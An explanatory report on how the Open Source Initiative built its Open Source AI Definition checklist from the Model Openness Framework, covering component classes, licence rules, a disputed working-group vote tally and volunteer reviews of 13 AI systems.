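# The Open Source AI Definition checklist and the Model Openness Framework

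## The Model Openness Framework and its list of components

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets out what a developer must release, and on what legal terms, for an AI system to count as open source. Version 1.0 was published on 28 October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition for software and approves licences under it. OSI issued a checklist alongside the definition. The checklist is a table of the code, data and documents that go into a model, and it marks those that a release must contain. OSI took the entries from the Model Openness Framework (MOF), a Linux Foundation scheme that rates a model release by which components it includes and under which licences. A component is a type of item produced in building a model, such as training code, a dataset or a model card (a short document on a model's intended uses, performance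 and risks).

### Why a model needs a list

The Open Source Definition requires a program's source code because that is the preferred form for modifying the program. A trained model has no single equivalent. Programmers write code that defines the model and trains it on data. Training produces a file of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Someone with only the parameters can run the model and adjust it with further training, but cannot inspect the original training data or repeat the training.

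Many developers have released little more than weights and called the result open source. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which 64.67% of models and 72.13% of datasets on the Hugging Face Hub, the main site for sharing models, had no licence. Other models carry restrictive licences. Some forbid using the model's outputs to train another model, and some require the user to negotiate a new licence once a set condition is met. Some people also fine-tune a restricted model and publish the result under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, although the original terms do not allow it. Critics call misleading claims of openness "openwashing". In *MOT*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, Brockmeier (2026) still found that many supposedly open-source language models fall short of OSI's software definition.

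The Open Source Initiative's response was the Open Source AI Definition (2024), which its board adopted on 27 October. The definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. It makes access to the preferred form for modification a precondition of these freedoms, and for machine learning it divides that form into three elements.

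- **Data information** is a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must cover all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explain how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list where to get the data that are public or that third parties supply, even for a fee.
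- **Code** means the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences.
- **Parameters** must be available under OSI-approved terms.

The datasets themselves are not on this list, and OSI gives no measure of "substantially equivalent". The elements are also broad, and a reviewer checking a release needs to know which files to look for. The MOF had already broken a model down to that level. In a forum thread, *Where to find the description of the "components"*, OSI acknowledged basing its list on the MOF paper, whose terms were in OSI's draft before the paper came out. The two projects also shared people. In *The Model Openness Framework*, the earlier version of the same paper, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) thank Stefano Maffulli and Justin Colannino of OSI among their reviewers.

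### Completeness, openness and the three classes

A producer who calls a model "open" may mean that anyone can download it, that its licence is permissive, that datasets come with it, or that the documentation is thorough. White and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by distinguishing completeness from openness. *Completeness* measures how many of the components from the model's development the producer has released. *Openness* means that each component's licence lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it without restriction. As with software, openness is a yes-or-no property, and the MOF's classes measure completeness among releases that meet the openness requirement.

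An earlier classification, which placed releases on a gradient, counted two older language models, GPT-J and BLOOM, as open. Under the MOF, GPT-J is open because its producer, EleutherAI, chose the Apache 2.0 licence. BLOOM is only "source-available" because its OpenRAIL licence restricts what users may do with it, and adding documentation would not change that classification.

The table below lists the 17 components as they appear in the October 2024 paper and in LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), a condensed set of requirements that followed in December. LF AI & Data is the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts the Generative AI Commons, the group responsible for the MOF. CDLA-Permissive-2.0 is a Linux Foundation licence for data, and CC-BY-4.0 is a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution.

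| Class | Component | Type | Accepted licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| III. Open Model | Model architecture | Code | OSI-approved |
| III | Final model parameters | Data | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; OSI-approved or open data licences accepted |
| III | Technical report (or research paper) | Documentation | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other open content licences accepted |
| III | Evaluation results | Documentation | As for the technical report |
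| III | Model card | Documentation | As for the technical report |
| III | Data card | Documentation | As for the technical report |
| III | Sample model outputs (optional) | Data or code | None |
| II. Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code | Code | OSI-approved |
| II | Inference code | Code | OSI-approved |
| II | Evaluation code | Code | OSI-approved |
| II | Evaluation data | Data | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; CC-BY-4.0 or open data licences accepted |
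| II | Supporting libraries and tools | Code | OSI-approved |
| I. Open Science | Research paper | Documentation | As for the technical report |
| I | Datasets | Data | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 or CC-BY-4.0 preferred; any licence or none accepted |
| I | Data preprocessing code | Code | OSI-approved |
| I | Intermediate model parameters, with log files | Data | As for the final parameters |
| I | Model metadata (optional) | Data | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; CC-BY-4.0 or open data licences accepted |

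Class III is the entry level, and each higher class includes everything in the one below it. Class III is enough for someone who wants to run a model, fine-tune it or build a product on it. White and colleagues also consider it enough for studying and modifying a model, though not for confirming the producer's claims. Class II lets outsiders rerun the benchmarks and debug the model. Class I is meant to allow an audit from start to finish and the reproduction of a similar model. OSI requires more than Class III for studying and modifying a model, but its definition does not match any single class, since it requires training code (Class II) and data-processing code (Class I) but not the datasets.

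Producers have some choice in how they package these components. Evaluation results may go in the technical report or the model card, and a research paper can replace the technical report. A producer who used a standard public benchmark need only give its name and version. The sources differ on whether supporting libraries are required. The class tables in the October paper and the specification list them as required, but they are optional in the paper's description of Class II and in FOSDEM conference slides by Le Hors (2025), the IBM engineer who edited the specification. The component's definition suggests a workable reading, in which producers must release the tools they wrote but need only provide documentation for other people's tools.

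### How a producer arrives at a class

The producer first lists every artefact that went into the model, with its version, location and licence, and then maps these artefacts onto the standard components. Several artefacts may fall under one component. For example, a tokenizer (the code that cuts text into units for the model) and a data loader both count as supporting tools. The producer then checks each licence against the accepted ones and looks for the highest class in which every required component is present and properly licensed.

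A release that lacks a component required for one class does not qualify for that class or any higher one. Suppose a laboratory publishes its architecture, weights, training code and evaluation suite under suitable licences, along with a technical report, results and a model card, but does not describe its training data anywhere. The release does not qualify for any class, because Class III requires a data card and the higher classes build on Class III.

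White and colleagues are less clear about a component released under a restrictive licence. Under one step of their procedure, a model with unsuitable licences cannot qualify for any class. Elsewhere they tell the producer to leave such a component out of the release's configuration file, and they allow a producer to withdraw a component and accept a lower class. In practice, the restricted component seems to count as missing.

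The configuration file is a machine-readable record of the result. It identifies the framework version and the release, including the release's producer, type, MOF class and any model it derives from. For each component, it gives a location, a standard licence identifier and the path to the licence text. The October paper requires this file in JSON. LF AI & Data allowed other formats in December. According to the specification's list of changes, it also made the file a recommendation, but the file's entry in the same document still has the word "MUST".

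Once the file is complete, the producer declares the model's class. No central authority awards or confirms it. Anyone who thinks a producer has misdescribed a model can file a dispute or complain to the organisation that hosts the project.

### Parameters as data

The licence column in the table assumes that parameters are data and that software licences suit them badly, which many developers would find odd. A model's architecture is code, but its parameters are arrays of numbers produced by training. Producers have commonly released both under Apache 2.0 or MIT. White and colleagues object that most permissive software licences do not refer to data or address the right to modify and redistribute parameters. They argue that open data licences deal better with privacy and data rights. They fear that a producer could wait until a model was widely used and then demand royalties, presumably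 by claiming that the software licence had never covered the parameters.

"The Model Openness Framework" calls this an untested legal grey area and cites no case of it happening. It only advises producers to keep architecture and parameters in separate files, each with its own licence, and still accepts OSI-approved software licences for parameters. A stricter rule would have excluded GPT-J, the paper's own example of an open model. OSI avoided the question in its definition, which prescribes no legal mechanism for parameters and allows that they may be "free by their nature".

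The Linux Foundation has since written OpenMDW, a licence meant for whole model distributions, and first issued it in 2025. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced version 1.1 on 28 May 2026, along with Nvidia's plan to use it for future releases of Nemotron and several other model families. If other producers follow, matching licence types to components will matter less than it did when the MOF's table was drawn up.

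### What changed between versions

Published descriptions of the MOF give either 16 or 17 components, mostly because they count the model parameters and the configuration file differently. The March 2024 paper, on which OSI based its checklist, lists 16 components plus the configuration file, with a single entry for model parameters. The October paper and the December specification split that entry into final and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters), which makes 17 components plus the configuration file. The October paper's procedure was not corrected and still refers to 16. Le Hors also reached 17, but by keeping the parameters as one item and counting the configuration file.

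The change to datasets is more substantial. In March 2024 the MOF required an open licence for them, but White and colleagues dropped that condition in a revision between the March and October texts. The revision mentions the XZ attack, an attempt to plant a backdoor in a widely used compression library, which came to light at the end of March 2024, so the new rule is later than the first version of the paper. They explained that most pre-training data is under copyright and that a model producer cannot license material that belongs to other people. They therefore made datasets optional except for Class I, which requires them but accepts any licence or none.

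The October paper keeps this rule in its definition of the component and in its licence table, and the specification repeats it. However, one sentence in the paper's limitations section still requires data to be under an open licence. That sentence is almost certainly left over from March, since the rest of both documents contradicts it.

The relaxed rule makes it possible for a model trained on web text to qualify for Class I, but it also makes Class I a weaker guarantee, because users can read the training data and may still have no legal right to copy it or train on it. For this one required component, the MOF prioritizes completeness over openness. OSI handled the same problem differently, by asking for a thorough description of the data instead of the data itself.

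The structure has been stable since. The abstract of *The Model Openness Framework* listed for NeurIPS 2025 still describes three tiers, and *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a presentation from May 2026, used the same classes and components as the year before.

### The Model Openness Tool

The Generative AI Commons built the Model Openness Tool (MOT) so that producers don't have to work through the specification by hand. The user enters a licence for each component, and the website returns a MOF class. LF AI & Data released a beta version at the AI_dev Europe conference in Paris. Visitors can browse a catalogue of rated models, evaluate their own model, or submit one for listing. Each catalogue page shows which of a model's components have valid licences, which have invalid licences and which the producer has not released.

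According to its readme, LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool* looks first for a licence attached to the component, then for one that the producer has declared for all code, all data or all documents, and then for one that covers the whole release. If it finds none, it treats the component as not open. Any open licence passes, but the tool gives a warning if the licence is the wrong type for the component. This is more lenient than the specification, which requires type-appropriate licences for every class unless it notes an exception. Le Hors, in line with the tool, presented matching the licence type to the component as a recommendation.

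The readme also lists special cases, such as a model card that already contains the information for a data card. The list omits unlicensed datasets, even though the MOF accepts them for Class I. Anyone can propose a new listing or a correction through the project's public GitHub repository. Producers of qualifying models receive a badge to display on their own pages, with a link back to the catalogue.

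### Limits that the authors admit

The framework depends on producers reporting honestly, as White and colleagues acknowledge. Their safeguards are the dispute process and the damage a false claim would do to a producer's reputation, but both work only if an outsider notices the false claim. Outsiders can check some components more easily than others. Anyone can see that inference code is missing, but a reader of a published dataset can't easily tell whether the producer also trained on other data.

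*The Model Openness Framework* designs its components around deep learning. The paper says the list also works for classical machine learning but not fully for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. It also acknowledges that three classes may miss nuances and that the MOF does not address the use of copyrighted material in training.

A MOF class does not measure a model's safety or quality. White and colleagues leave bias, fairness, performance testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), security and privacy outside the framework's scope because they think other methods handle them better. Still, outsiders can audit a model more easily when they have its code and data.

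Another limit of the MOF is that its measure of completeness covers only whether components are available. White and colleagues deliberately kept it separate from thoroughness. Le Hors has since described completeness more broadly, as information that is comprehensive, well documented and usable without further resources. But the tool records only whether a component is present and which licence applies, so a data card of two vague paragraphs can earn the same credit as one that traces every source.

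## The vote on which components to require, and the first checklists

The MOF rates a release by how many components it includes. OSI wanted a yes-or-no test, so it had to decide which components to require. In January and February 2024 it convened four working groups, each covering one AI system, and asked their members to vote on the components in a pre-release version of the MOF list. OSI had hired Do Big Good, a participatory design firm, to manage the process, and Mer Joyce of that firm compiled the votes.

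In its final report on the process, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) lists 32 members across the four groups: eight for Llama 2, eight for BLOOM, six for Pythia and ten for OpenCV. Some had answered public calls, and Do Big Good recruited others through outreach to women, people of colour and people from the Global South. Each group also included people who had built or advised on its system. The groups' own reports give slightly different lists. The Llama 2 report, for instance, names six members besides OSI's convener and the facilitator.

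### Why these four systems

OSI chose the systems for their differences. Llama 2 is a commercial language model from Meta, with a restrictive licence and little published science. BLOOM came from an open science project that released a great deal, but also under a restrictive licence. Pythia, from EleutherAI, is an open science project with a permissive licence. OpenCV is an open-source computer vision library whose machine-learning parts are unrelated to text generation. OSI had planned to review four or five systems, "ideally not just LLMs", according to its slides for a conference early that year, *FOSDEM 2024 Open Source AI* (2024).

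Forum participants objected to the choice of systems when OSI posted the results in *Report on working group recommendations*. One pointed out that two of the four systems had proprietary licences, while Mistral, which had published language models under Apache 2.0, had no group. Another asked why OSI would study models that had no chance of meeting the definition, and whether it was preparing to accept restrictive licences. OSI answered that licences were irrelevant at this stage because the groups were only identifying what a person needs to exercise the four freedoms, and a later step would deal with legal terms. It added that the votes were very similar across the four systems, so it would probably learn nothing new from a Mistral group, and that it had a fixed release schedule.

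The point about licences is sound, since a restrictive licence does not change which files someone needs to retrain a model. The claim that the votes were similar is weaker, because the BLOOM group cast 20 votes for "supporting tools" and the Llama 2 group cast none, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from BLOOM working group*.

### What the members voted on

The groups took using an AI system to mean giving it an input and getting an output, and modifying it to mean getting a different output. Sharing it meant letting other people do the same. Studying it meant learning how the developers had built it, what biases it had and why it gave a particular output. Members voted on each component separately under each of these four freedoms, so one person could give a component up to four votes.

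In its report, which the Open Source Initiative posted on the forum, the Llama 2 group left open whether the freedom to study should meet the standard of open science or a more modest one, such as being able to find out why a system classifies a train as a cat. The answer matters a great deal for training datasets. In the Open Source Initiative's *Report from Pythia working group*, members noted that some users may need the data, or thorough documentation of it, to check compliance with privacy law. The BLOOM group suggested splitting up the catch-all row for "other libraries or code artifacts", the row that ended up with the most votes.

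### The scoring rule and the result

Joyce added up each component's votes across all four groups and all four freedoms, and compared the sum with μ, the mean number of votes per component. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives thresholds for four bands:

- over 2μ: required
- 1.5μ to 2μ: likely required
- 0.5μ to μ: likely not required
- under 0.5μ: not required

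This leaves a gap between μ and 1.5μ. In the Open Source Initiative's September 2024 forum thread *We heard you*, a staff member described that range as "maybe".

The table below shows the bands OSI published on 1 March 2024. The vote totals are from a recount a forum participant made in September, and exclude the negative votes OSI originally counted. Two totals combine rows that were worded differently in different groups.

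| Component | OSI's band, March 2024 | Votes, September recount |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting libraries and tools | Required | 49, plus 30 for a separate "supporting tools" row |
| Training, validation and testing code | Required | 46 (combined) |
| Inference code | Required | 43 |
| Model parameters | Required | 42 |
| Model architecture | Required | 37 |
| Data preprocessing code | Likely required | 35 |
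| Training datasets | Maybe required | 28 |
| Testing datasets | Maybe required | 27 |
| Usage documentation | Maybe required | 23 |
| Research paper | Maybe required | 22 |
| Benchmarking datasets | Likely not required | 22 |
| Validation datasets | Likely not required | 19 |
| Evaluation code | Likely not required | 17 |
| All other data documentation | Likely not required | 17 |
| Model card | Likely not required | 15 |
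| Evaluation results | Not required | 11 (combined) |
| Code for running benchmark tests | Not required | 10 |
| Sample model outputs | Not required | 8 |
| Technical report | Not required | 8 |
| Data card | Not required | 7 |
| Evaluation data | Not required | 7 |
| Model metadata | Not required | 6 |

A checklist has to mark each component as either required or optional, so OSI had to choose a cutoff. Version 0.0.6 of the definition, which OSI released on 10 March, required every component rated "likely required" or higher and made the rest optional. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in the Llama 2 group, had asked how OSI would decide. Joyce replied that there was "a pretty big drop-off" in votes between data preprocessing code and the datasets and documentation below it. OSI's final report calls the cutoff arbitrary and gives a different reason for it, which was to test whether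 a definition that did not require training datasets would let in systems that were clearly not open source.

Adding up the votes across all four freedoms put training datasets at a disadvantage. A component needed only to study a system collects votes under one freedom rather than four, even though OSI's definition requires all four freedoms. In the Llama 2, Pythia and BLOOM groups, training datasets received 11 votes under "study" and model parameters received 10. Across all four freedoms, the same groups gave the parameters 36 votes and the datasets 18.

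### The September 2024 recount

Six months later, a forum participant called Sam, who was working on an open-source AI project at the volunteer laboratory Kwaai, challenged the tally. An OSI staff member had put the total for training datasets at 20. Sam counted the votes by hand, checked them against the four groups' reports and got 28.

| Needed in order to | BLOOM | OpenCV | Pythia | Llama 2 | All four groups |
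|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the system | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Modify it | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Use it | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Share it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All four freedoms | 11 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 28 |

The difference came from the Llama 2 group, whose members could vote −1 for "not necessary" as well as +1. OSI had subtracted these votes from the total for all four groups, although the other three groups could not vote −1. Training datasets lost eight votes this way, five of them under "use". A Llama 2 member who thought nobody needs the training data just to run a model could therefore cancel the vote of a BLOOM member who needed the data to study one.

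Sam attributed 49 of the 92 negative votes across all components to Zacchiroli. Zacchiroli was taken aback and replied that he had consistently voted that training datasets were necessary for both study and modification. Sam also objected that the group included two Meta employees, one of whom had voted against requiring data.

In *We heard you*, an OSI staff member called Nick passed on Joyce's explanation that she had dropped the negative option after the Llama 2 group because it made voting more complicated. He agreed that the −1 votes should count as zero, wrote that "Sam's analysis is correct" and apologised for the mistake. Yet OSI's final report says that removing the negative votes and retabulating the data produced the same results.

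The component totals that Sam posted in *We heard you* show that both statements can be true. They cover 27 rows and add up to 529 votes, so μ is 529 ÷ 27, or about 19.6. The "Maybe required" range then runs from 19.6 to 29.4, which still includes training datasets, with 28 votes.

The figure of 27 rows is too high, however. The Llama 2 and Pythia groups voted separately on training, testing and validation code, while the other two groups had a single row for all of it, and evaluation results also appear under two names. Merging these rows leaves 23, which raises μ to 23.0 and moves the "maybe" band to between 23 and 34.5. Training datasets stay in that band. They were also in it before the negative votes were removed, with 20 votes against a mean of somewhere between 16 and 19. Removing those votes raised both the datasets' total and the mean.

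OSI's claim of "same results" holds for the list of required components, but not for every band. With μ at 23.0, exactly six components score above 1.5μ (34.5), the same six that version 0.0.6 required. Data preprocessing code exceeds that threshold by half a vote. Three of the six (inference code, parameters and architecture) drop from "required" to "likely required".

Sam went further and concluded that the corrected votes supported requiring training data. One of Sam's arguments was that training, validation and testing code was on the required list with only 25 votes. But those votes came from just two groups, and adding the other groups' votes for training code alone brings the total to 38.

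Sam also proposed merging the training and testing datasets, which would add four votes for a total of 32. Sam calculated that this would make them "required", but 32 reaches the 2μ threshold only if the mean, μ, is 16 or less, so Sam seems to have compared the corrected votes with the old mean. With the corrected mean, the merged row would be "likely required" if the code rows stayed separate, which would have put it on the checklist. If the code rows were merged too, it would be "maybe required" again. It is hard to justify merging only the data rows, but a rule this sensitive to how rows are grouped is a poor way to decide whether the datasets should be required.

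The drop-off that Joyce saw does not settle where training datasets belong either. On the corrected totals, data preprocessing code has 35 votes, the separate "supporting tools" row has 30 and training datasets have 28. Sam tried to find a less arbitrary cut with k-means clustering, a method that sorts numbers into a chosen number of groups around their averages. Training datasets fell in the upper group when he used two groups, along with usage documentation, benchmarking datasets and the research paper, but in the middle group when he used three. The result therefore depends on the number of groups chosen, much as it depended on OSI's choice of band.

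### A signal of priorities

OSI mainly defended the vote by saying that it was never meant to decide the matter. Its final report describes the tally as a signal of which components stakeholders considered most important, and says the public could then criticise it on the forum. In the September thread, OSI said that the process "was not supposed to be democratic" and that the results did not represent a consensus, but that it had designed the process to be inclusive and to represent a wide range of interests. That last claim is hard to reconcile with a statement Sam quotes in *The Missing Third Leg*, in which OSI told a public meeting that the results were not meant to be scientific, representative or democratic.

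Zacchiroli partly agreed with OSI. He thought voting was a bad way to settle complex technical questions and the argument over the tally was mostly a distraction. He also thought OSI was entitled to make what he saw as a political and pragmatic decision not to require training data. He only asked OSI to stop presenting the decision as a working group consensus, because he read the votes as an even split. The recount supports his reading, with 15 votes under "study" from 32 listed members, just under half.

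### From six required rows to eleven

The checklist in version 0.0.6 had six required rows. Four were for code: data preprocessing, training and testing, inference, and supporting libraries and tools. The other two were for the model's architecture and its parameters. Fifteen components were optional, though OSI said it would appreciate their release. These included all four kinds of dataset (training, testing, validation and benchmarking).

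The text of version 0.0.6 of the Open Source Initiative's definition required "sufficiently detailed information on how the system was trained", including where the datasets came from and how the developer had selected, labelled and cleaned them. The checklist had no row for any of this, so a reviewer who used only the checklist could have passed a system whose developer had disclosed nothing about its data.

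The Open Source Initiative closed this gap in version 0.0.7, which followed the publication of the MOF paper on 21 March. It added five required rows under the heading "data transparency":

- training methodologies and techniques
- the scope and characteristics of the training data
- the provenance of the data, including how the developer obtained and selected them
- labelling procedures, if the developer used any
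- the method of cleaning the data

These rows came from the text of 0.0.6, not from the vote. The working groups had put the data card in "not required" and all other data documentation in "likely not required", so OSI was asking for more description of the data than its volunteers had asked for. The datasets themselves remained optional. OSI also renamed the table from a checklist for evaluating legal documents to one for evaluating machine learning systems.

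Version 0.0.8, in April, kept the same eleven rows and changed the heading to "data information". It also introduced the "skilled person" test, which version 1.0 keeps without the original words "using the same or similar data". The text on parameters became more lenient. Earlier drafts said a release should, where applicable, include checkpoints from key stages of training, while 0.0.8 gave these only as an example of what it might include.

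### The legal labels

The right-hand column of the checklist set the legal terms for each component, and OSI revised it in every draft.

| Required rows | 0.0.6 | 0.0.7 | 0.0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (four rows) and model architecture | OSI-compliant licence | OSI-compliant licence | OSI-approved licence |
| Model parameters | To be defined | Terms compatible with open source principles | OSD-conformant terms |
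| Data descriptions (five rows) | No such rows | OSI-compliant licence | OSD-compliant licence |

In version 0.0.8, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) replaced the label "OSI-compliant" with three others, but did not define them there. The old label was unclear because OSI approves licences, and a reader could not tell whether a compliant licence had to be an approved one. One of the new labels, "OSI-approved", has a well-established meaning. It means that OSI has reviewed and accepted the licence, as it has with Apache 2.0 and MIT. The other two refer to the Open Source Definition (OSD).

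An "OSD-compliant" licence is presumably one that meets the OSD's criteria, whether or not OSI has reviewed it. That meaning would suit the data rows, which call for written descriptions, because developers often publish documents under licences not written for software, such as CC-BY-4.0, the MOF's preferred licence for documentation. The same label applied to the optional datasets, model cards and papers.

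The label "OSD-conformant terms" applied only to the parameters. "Conformant" probably differs little from "compliant", but the word "terms" is important. Because there are legal doubts about licensing parameters, "terms" allows for a contract or some other legal instrument, provided that it allows what the OSD allows. However, volunteer reviewers had little guidance in applying the label, since there was no list of conformant terms to check against.

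## Testing the draft checklist on 13 AI systems

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) now had a list of eleven required components, none of them a dataset, and wanted to know which AI systems would meet it. Volunteers checked 13 systems against versions 0.0.6 to 0.0.8 of the definition, mostly in May 2024, in what OSI called the validation phase. In its final report, OSI framed its hypothesis as a question: would a definition that does not require training datasets still admit Pythia and exclude Grok, Phi and Llama?

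OSI wanted Pythia to qualify because EleutherAI had documented it thoroughly. But Pythia's training dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, so a rule requiring datasets might have excluded it. OSI did not regard xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi or Meta's Llama as open source, and worried that a rule that didn't require datasets would let them in. OSI's board had also asked for examples of real systems that met the definition.

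OSI therefore knew which answers it wanted before the reviews began. Checking for expected answers is a sensible way to catch a flawed definition, but getting four of them is weak evidence that the definition would classify less obvious systems correctly.

### How the reviews worked

The procedure came from a smaller exercise in April, which OSI described in *Report of working group document review* (2024). Members of the earlier working groups had looked up the legal documents for Llama 2, Pythia, BLOOM and OpenCV. For each required component, a reviewer searched for the licence, research paper or other document that covered it and linked it in a public spreadsheet. The reviewer then read the document and recorded whether it allowed people to use, study, modify and share the component. Under version 0.0.8, that meant up to 44 judgements per system, four for each of the eleven rows.

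OSI called for more volunteers in early May to confirm that the definition worked as intended and to find out where it failed, according to its *Open Source AI Definition* update of 6 May. The call added seven language models to the original four systems. Two more entries came later. LLM360, a project that publishes its models' training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, reviewed its own models. Merlijn Sebrechts of Ghent University asked to audit Viking, a model for Nordic languages that Silo AI had presented as open source.

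| System | Maker | Reviewers from the maker | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | Snowflake | 0 | 1 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 1 | 1 |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | 0 | 2 |
| Grok | xAI | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 2 | 2 |
| LLM360 (Amber and CrystalCoder) | LLM360 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral (Mixtral 8x7B) | Mistral | 0 | 3 |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI (AI2) | 0 | 2 |
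| OpenCV | OpenCV | 0 | 1 |
| Phi-2 | Microsoft | 0 | 1 |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 3 | 1 |
| T5 | Google | 0 | 1 |
| Viking | Silo AI | 0 | 1 |

Twenty-one people filled these 25 places. OSI wanted each system to have at least one reviewer with no ties to its maker, and found one for every system except LLM360, which certified itself.

The makers of the seven systems added in May took no part in reviewing them. Joyce's *Initial Report on Definition Validation* (2024) gives this as the main reason those reviews went so badly, and contrasts them with the first four systems, whose makers had contributed. For OpenCV, one of those four, Joyce must have meant a contribution to the earlier vote, because the April document review lists no reviewer from the project.

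### What the reviewers ran into

Amanda Casari and her Google colleague Abdoulaye Diack reviewed OLMo and found no single place that listed its artefacts with the licence for each. OLMo should still have been one of the easier systems to review, because AI2 had launched it recently, its blog posts brought much of the information together, and its source repositories were mostly up to date. Casari also found the other reviewers' notes and the group's email thread helpful.

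The reviewers also had trouble deciding which artefact belonged in which row, even with the MOF paper to refer to. In their notes, they asked whether a row meant the publication, the white paper or the source code. Some white papers had no copyright statement in the text or in the directory that held them, so the reviewers could not tell whether any legal document applied.

Reviewers of other systems had similar problems. One told Joyce that a system's source code could be in several repositories and its documentation in several technical reports or blog posts. Some rows made this worse by combining several artefacts. "Training, validation and testing code" was a single row, so a reviewer who found a licence for the training code but none for the testing code had no obvious way to fill in the row.

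Under the MOF, the producer, who has access to all the files, does this sorting. OSI used the MOF's components but asked outsiders to do the sorting.

Reviewers also had difficulty with the legal labels. Six of the eleven rows, those for the parameters and the five data descriptions, required terms "compliant" or "conformant" with the Open Source Definition. OSI had given reviewers definitions of both words, but they asked for more guidance on components that were not software. Casari wrote that she and Diack did not feel equipped to make these judgements. She suggested that OSI's licensing committee draw up a starting list of acceptable terms, perhaps with Creative Commons.

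Another reviewer proposed not checking the four freedoms one by one, arguing that a legal document that is OSI-approved, compliant or conformant already guarantees them all. Reviewers would have made one judgement per row instead of four, but for six rows it would still have been the one Casari and Diack felt unable to make.

Most volunteers could not finish their reviews or reach a conclusion. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024) slides for a town hall on 31 May set out a plan to finish by 10 June. OSI would recruit more volunteers, interview reviewers about what had stopped them, and ask the systems' makers to fill in the blanks. It was also considering replacing the spreadsheet with a simpler evaluation card. When a forum participant asked in September for a final write-up, Joyce replied that OSI had not been able to make much more progress without the makers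 and posted a screenshot of the current results.

### The verdicts

OSI still published verdicts. In June, its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, reported in the Open Source Initiative's *Members Newsletter* (2024) that, as expected, OLMo and Pythia had passed and Llama, Falcon, Grok and Mistral had failed. He thought the draft seemed to be working. The table below combines OSI's later list with the reasons OSI staff and forum participants gave during the process.

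| Model | Published verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Passed | Code, papers and data information available |
| OLMo | Passed | Data information available |
| Amber and CrystalCoder | Passed | None beyond LLM360's own review |
| T5 | Passed | None |
| BLOOM | Would pass with another licence | Restrictive licence |
| StarCoder2 | Would pass with another licence | Restrictive licence |
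| Falcon | Would pass with another licence | Licence; in June, lack of data information |
| Llama 2 | Failed | Lack of data information; restrictive licence |
| Grok | Failed | Lack of data information |
| Phi-2 | Failed | Nothing specific |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Failed | No data preprocessing code under an OSI-approved licence; lack of data information |
| Arctic, OpenCV and Viking | None | None |

The final report says the middle group would pass if they changed their licences. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says they would "probably" pass, which suits the state of the reviews better. As reasons for the failures, the final report mentions only missing components, while the answers give missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both.

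Pythia's pass has the best support, because its review involved three people from EleutherAI, who knew where everything was, and an outsider from Samsung. T5 passed with one reviewer. Amber and CrystalCoder passed based on what their maker, LLM360, said about them, but LLM360 publishes enough for outsiders to check much of it. Its forum thread, *Draft v0.0.8 Review from LLM360*, also links to three fine-tuned chat models, but OSI's list names only the two base models.

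OLMo's pass is harder to explain because its reviewers had said they could not judge whether non-software licences were compliant or conformant. More than half the required rows depended on that judgement, and OSI did not say who had made it.

The failing verdicts have a different weakness, because an empty cell in the spreadsheet could mean either that the maker had not released a component or that the reviewer had not found it. This matters less for Llama 2, since two of its reviewers worked at Meta and could have pointed to any documents the others missed. Grok and Phi-2 had only outside reviewers, so their verdicts, though very likely right, are based only on reviewers not having found the files.

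### Mixtral as an example

Mixtral 8x7B is the clearest case of a single component deciding a verdict. Mistral had released the weights under Apache 2.0, so their licence was no obstacle, and the verdict depended on the components that Mistral had not released openly. Llama 2, by contrast, would have failed on its licence whatever else Meta released.

Three outsiders reviewed Mixtral, including Cailean Osborne, a co-author of the MOF paper. But Joyce based the published decision on a source outside the review, "Opening up ChatGPT", a public list on which the researchers Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse rate the openness of language models. An OSI staff member had pointed Joyce to the list. Joyce concluded from it that Mistral had not released its data preprocessing code under an OSI-approved licence, and classified Mixtral as not meeting the definition.

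The checklist does not allow a partial pass, so this one row, which had only narrowly become a requirement, was enough to rule Mixtral out. Even without it, OSI would have had a reason to fail Mixtral, because Maffulli was telling the forum at about the same time that Mistral did not share data information.

The evidence was second-hand, and OSI did not fully trust the people who had compiled it. In the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* (2024), Maffulli questioned Dingemanse's criteria for data. Dingemanse had given full marks to a fine-tuned version of Pythia whose training data, as far as Maffulli could tell, consisted of Google Drive links that could stop working. The Mixtral verdict is probably reliable, because it is easier to establish whether a company has published its preprocessing code than whether its data are adequate. Joyce also invited corrections from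 anyone with better information.

### Missing and inconsistent results

The Open Source Initiative said its list of verdicts covered all the systems it had analysed. But the list does not match the 13 systems named later in the same report. It omits Arctic, OpenCV and Viking, and includes StarCoder2, which is not one of the 13.

Arctic had one reviewer, from a Spanish university, and OSI never published a result. Before the Viking review began, Joyce warned Sebrechts that reviewers usually needed the maker's help. Sebrechts had no contact at Silo AI, Viking's maker, and offered to message the company. OpenCV's document review was incomplete in April. Because OSI published no verdict on OpenCV, all the published verdicts are on language models, and the exercise provides no evidence of how the checklist works for other kinds of machine learning.

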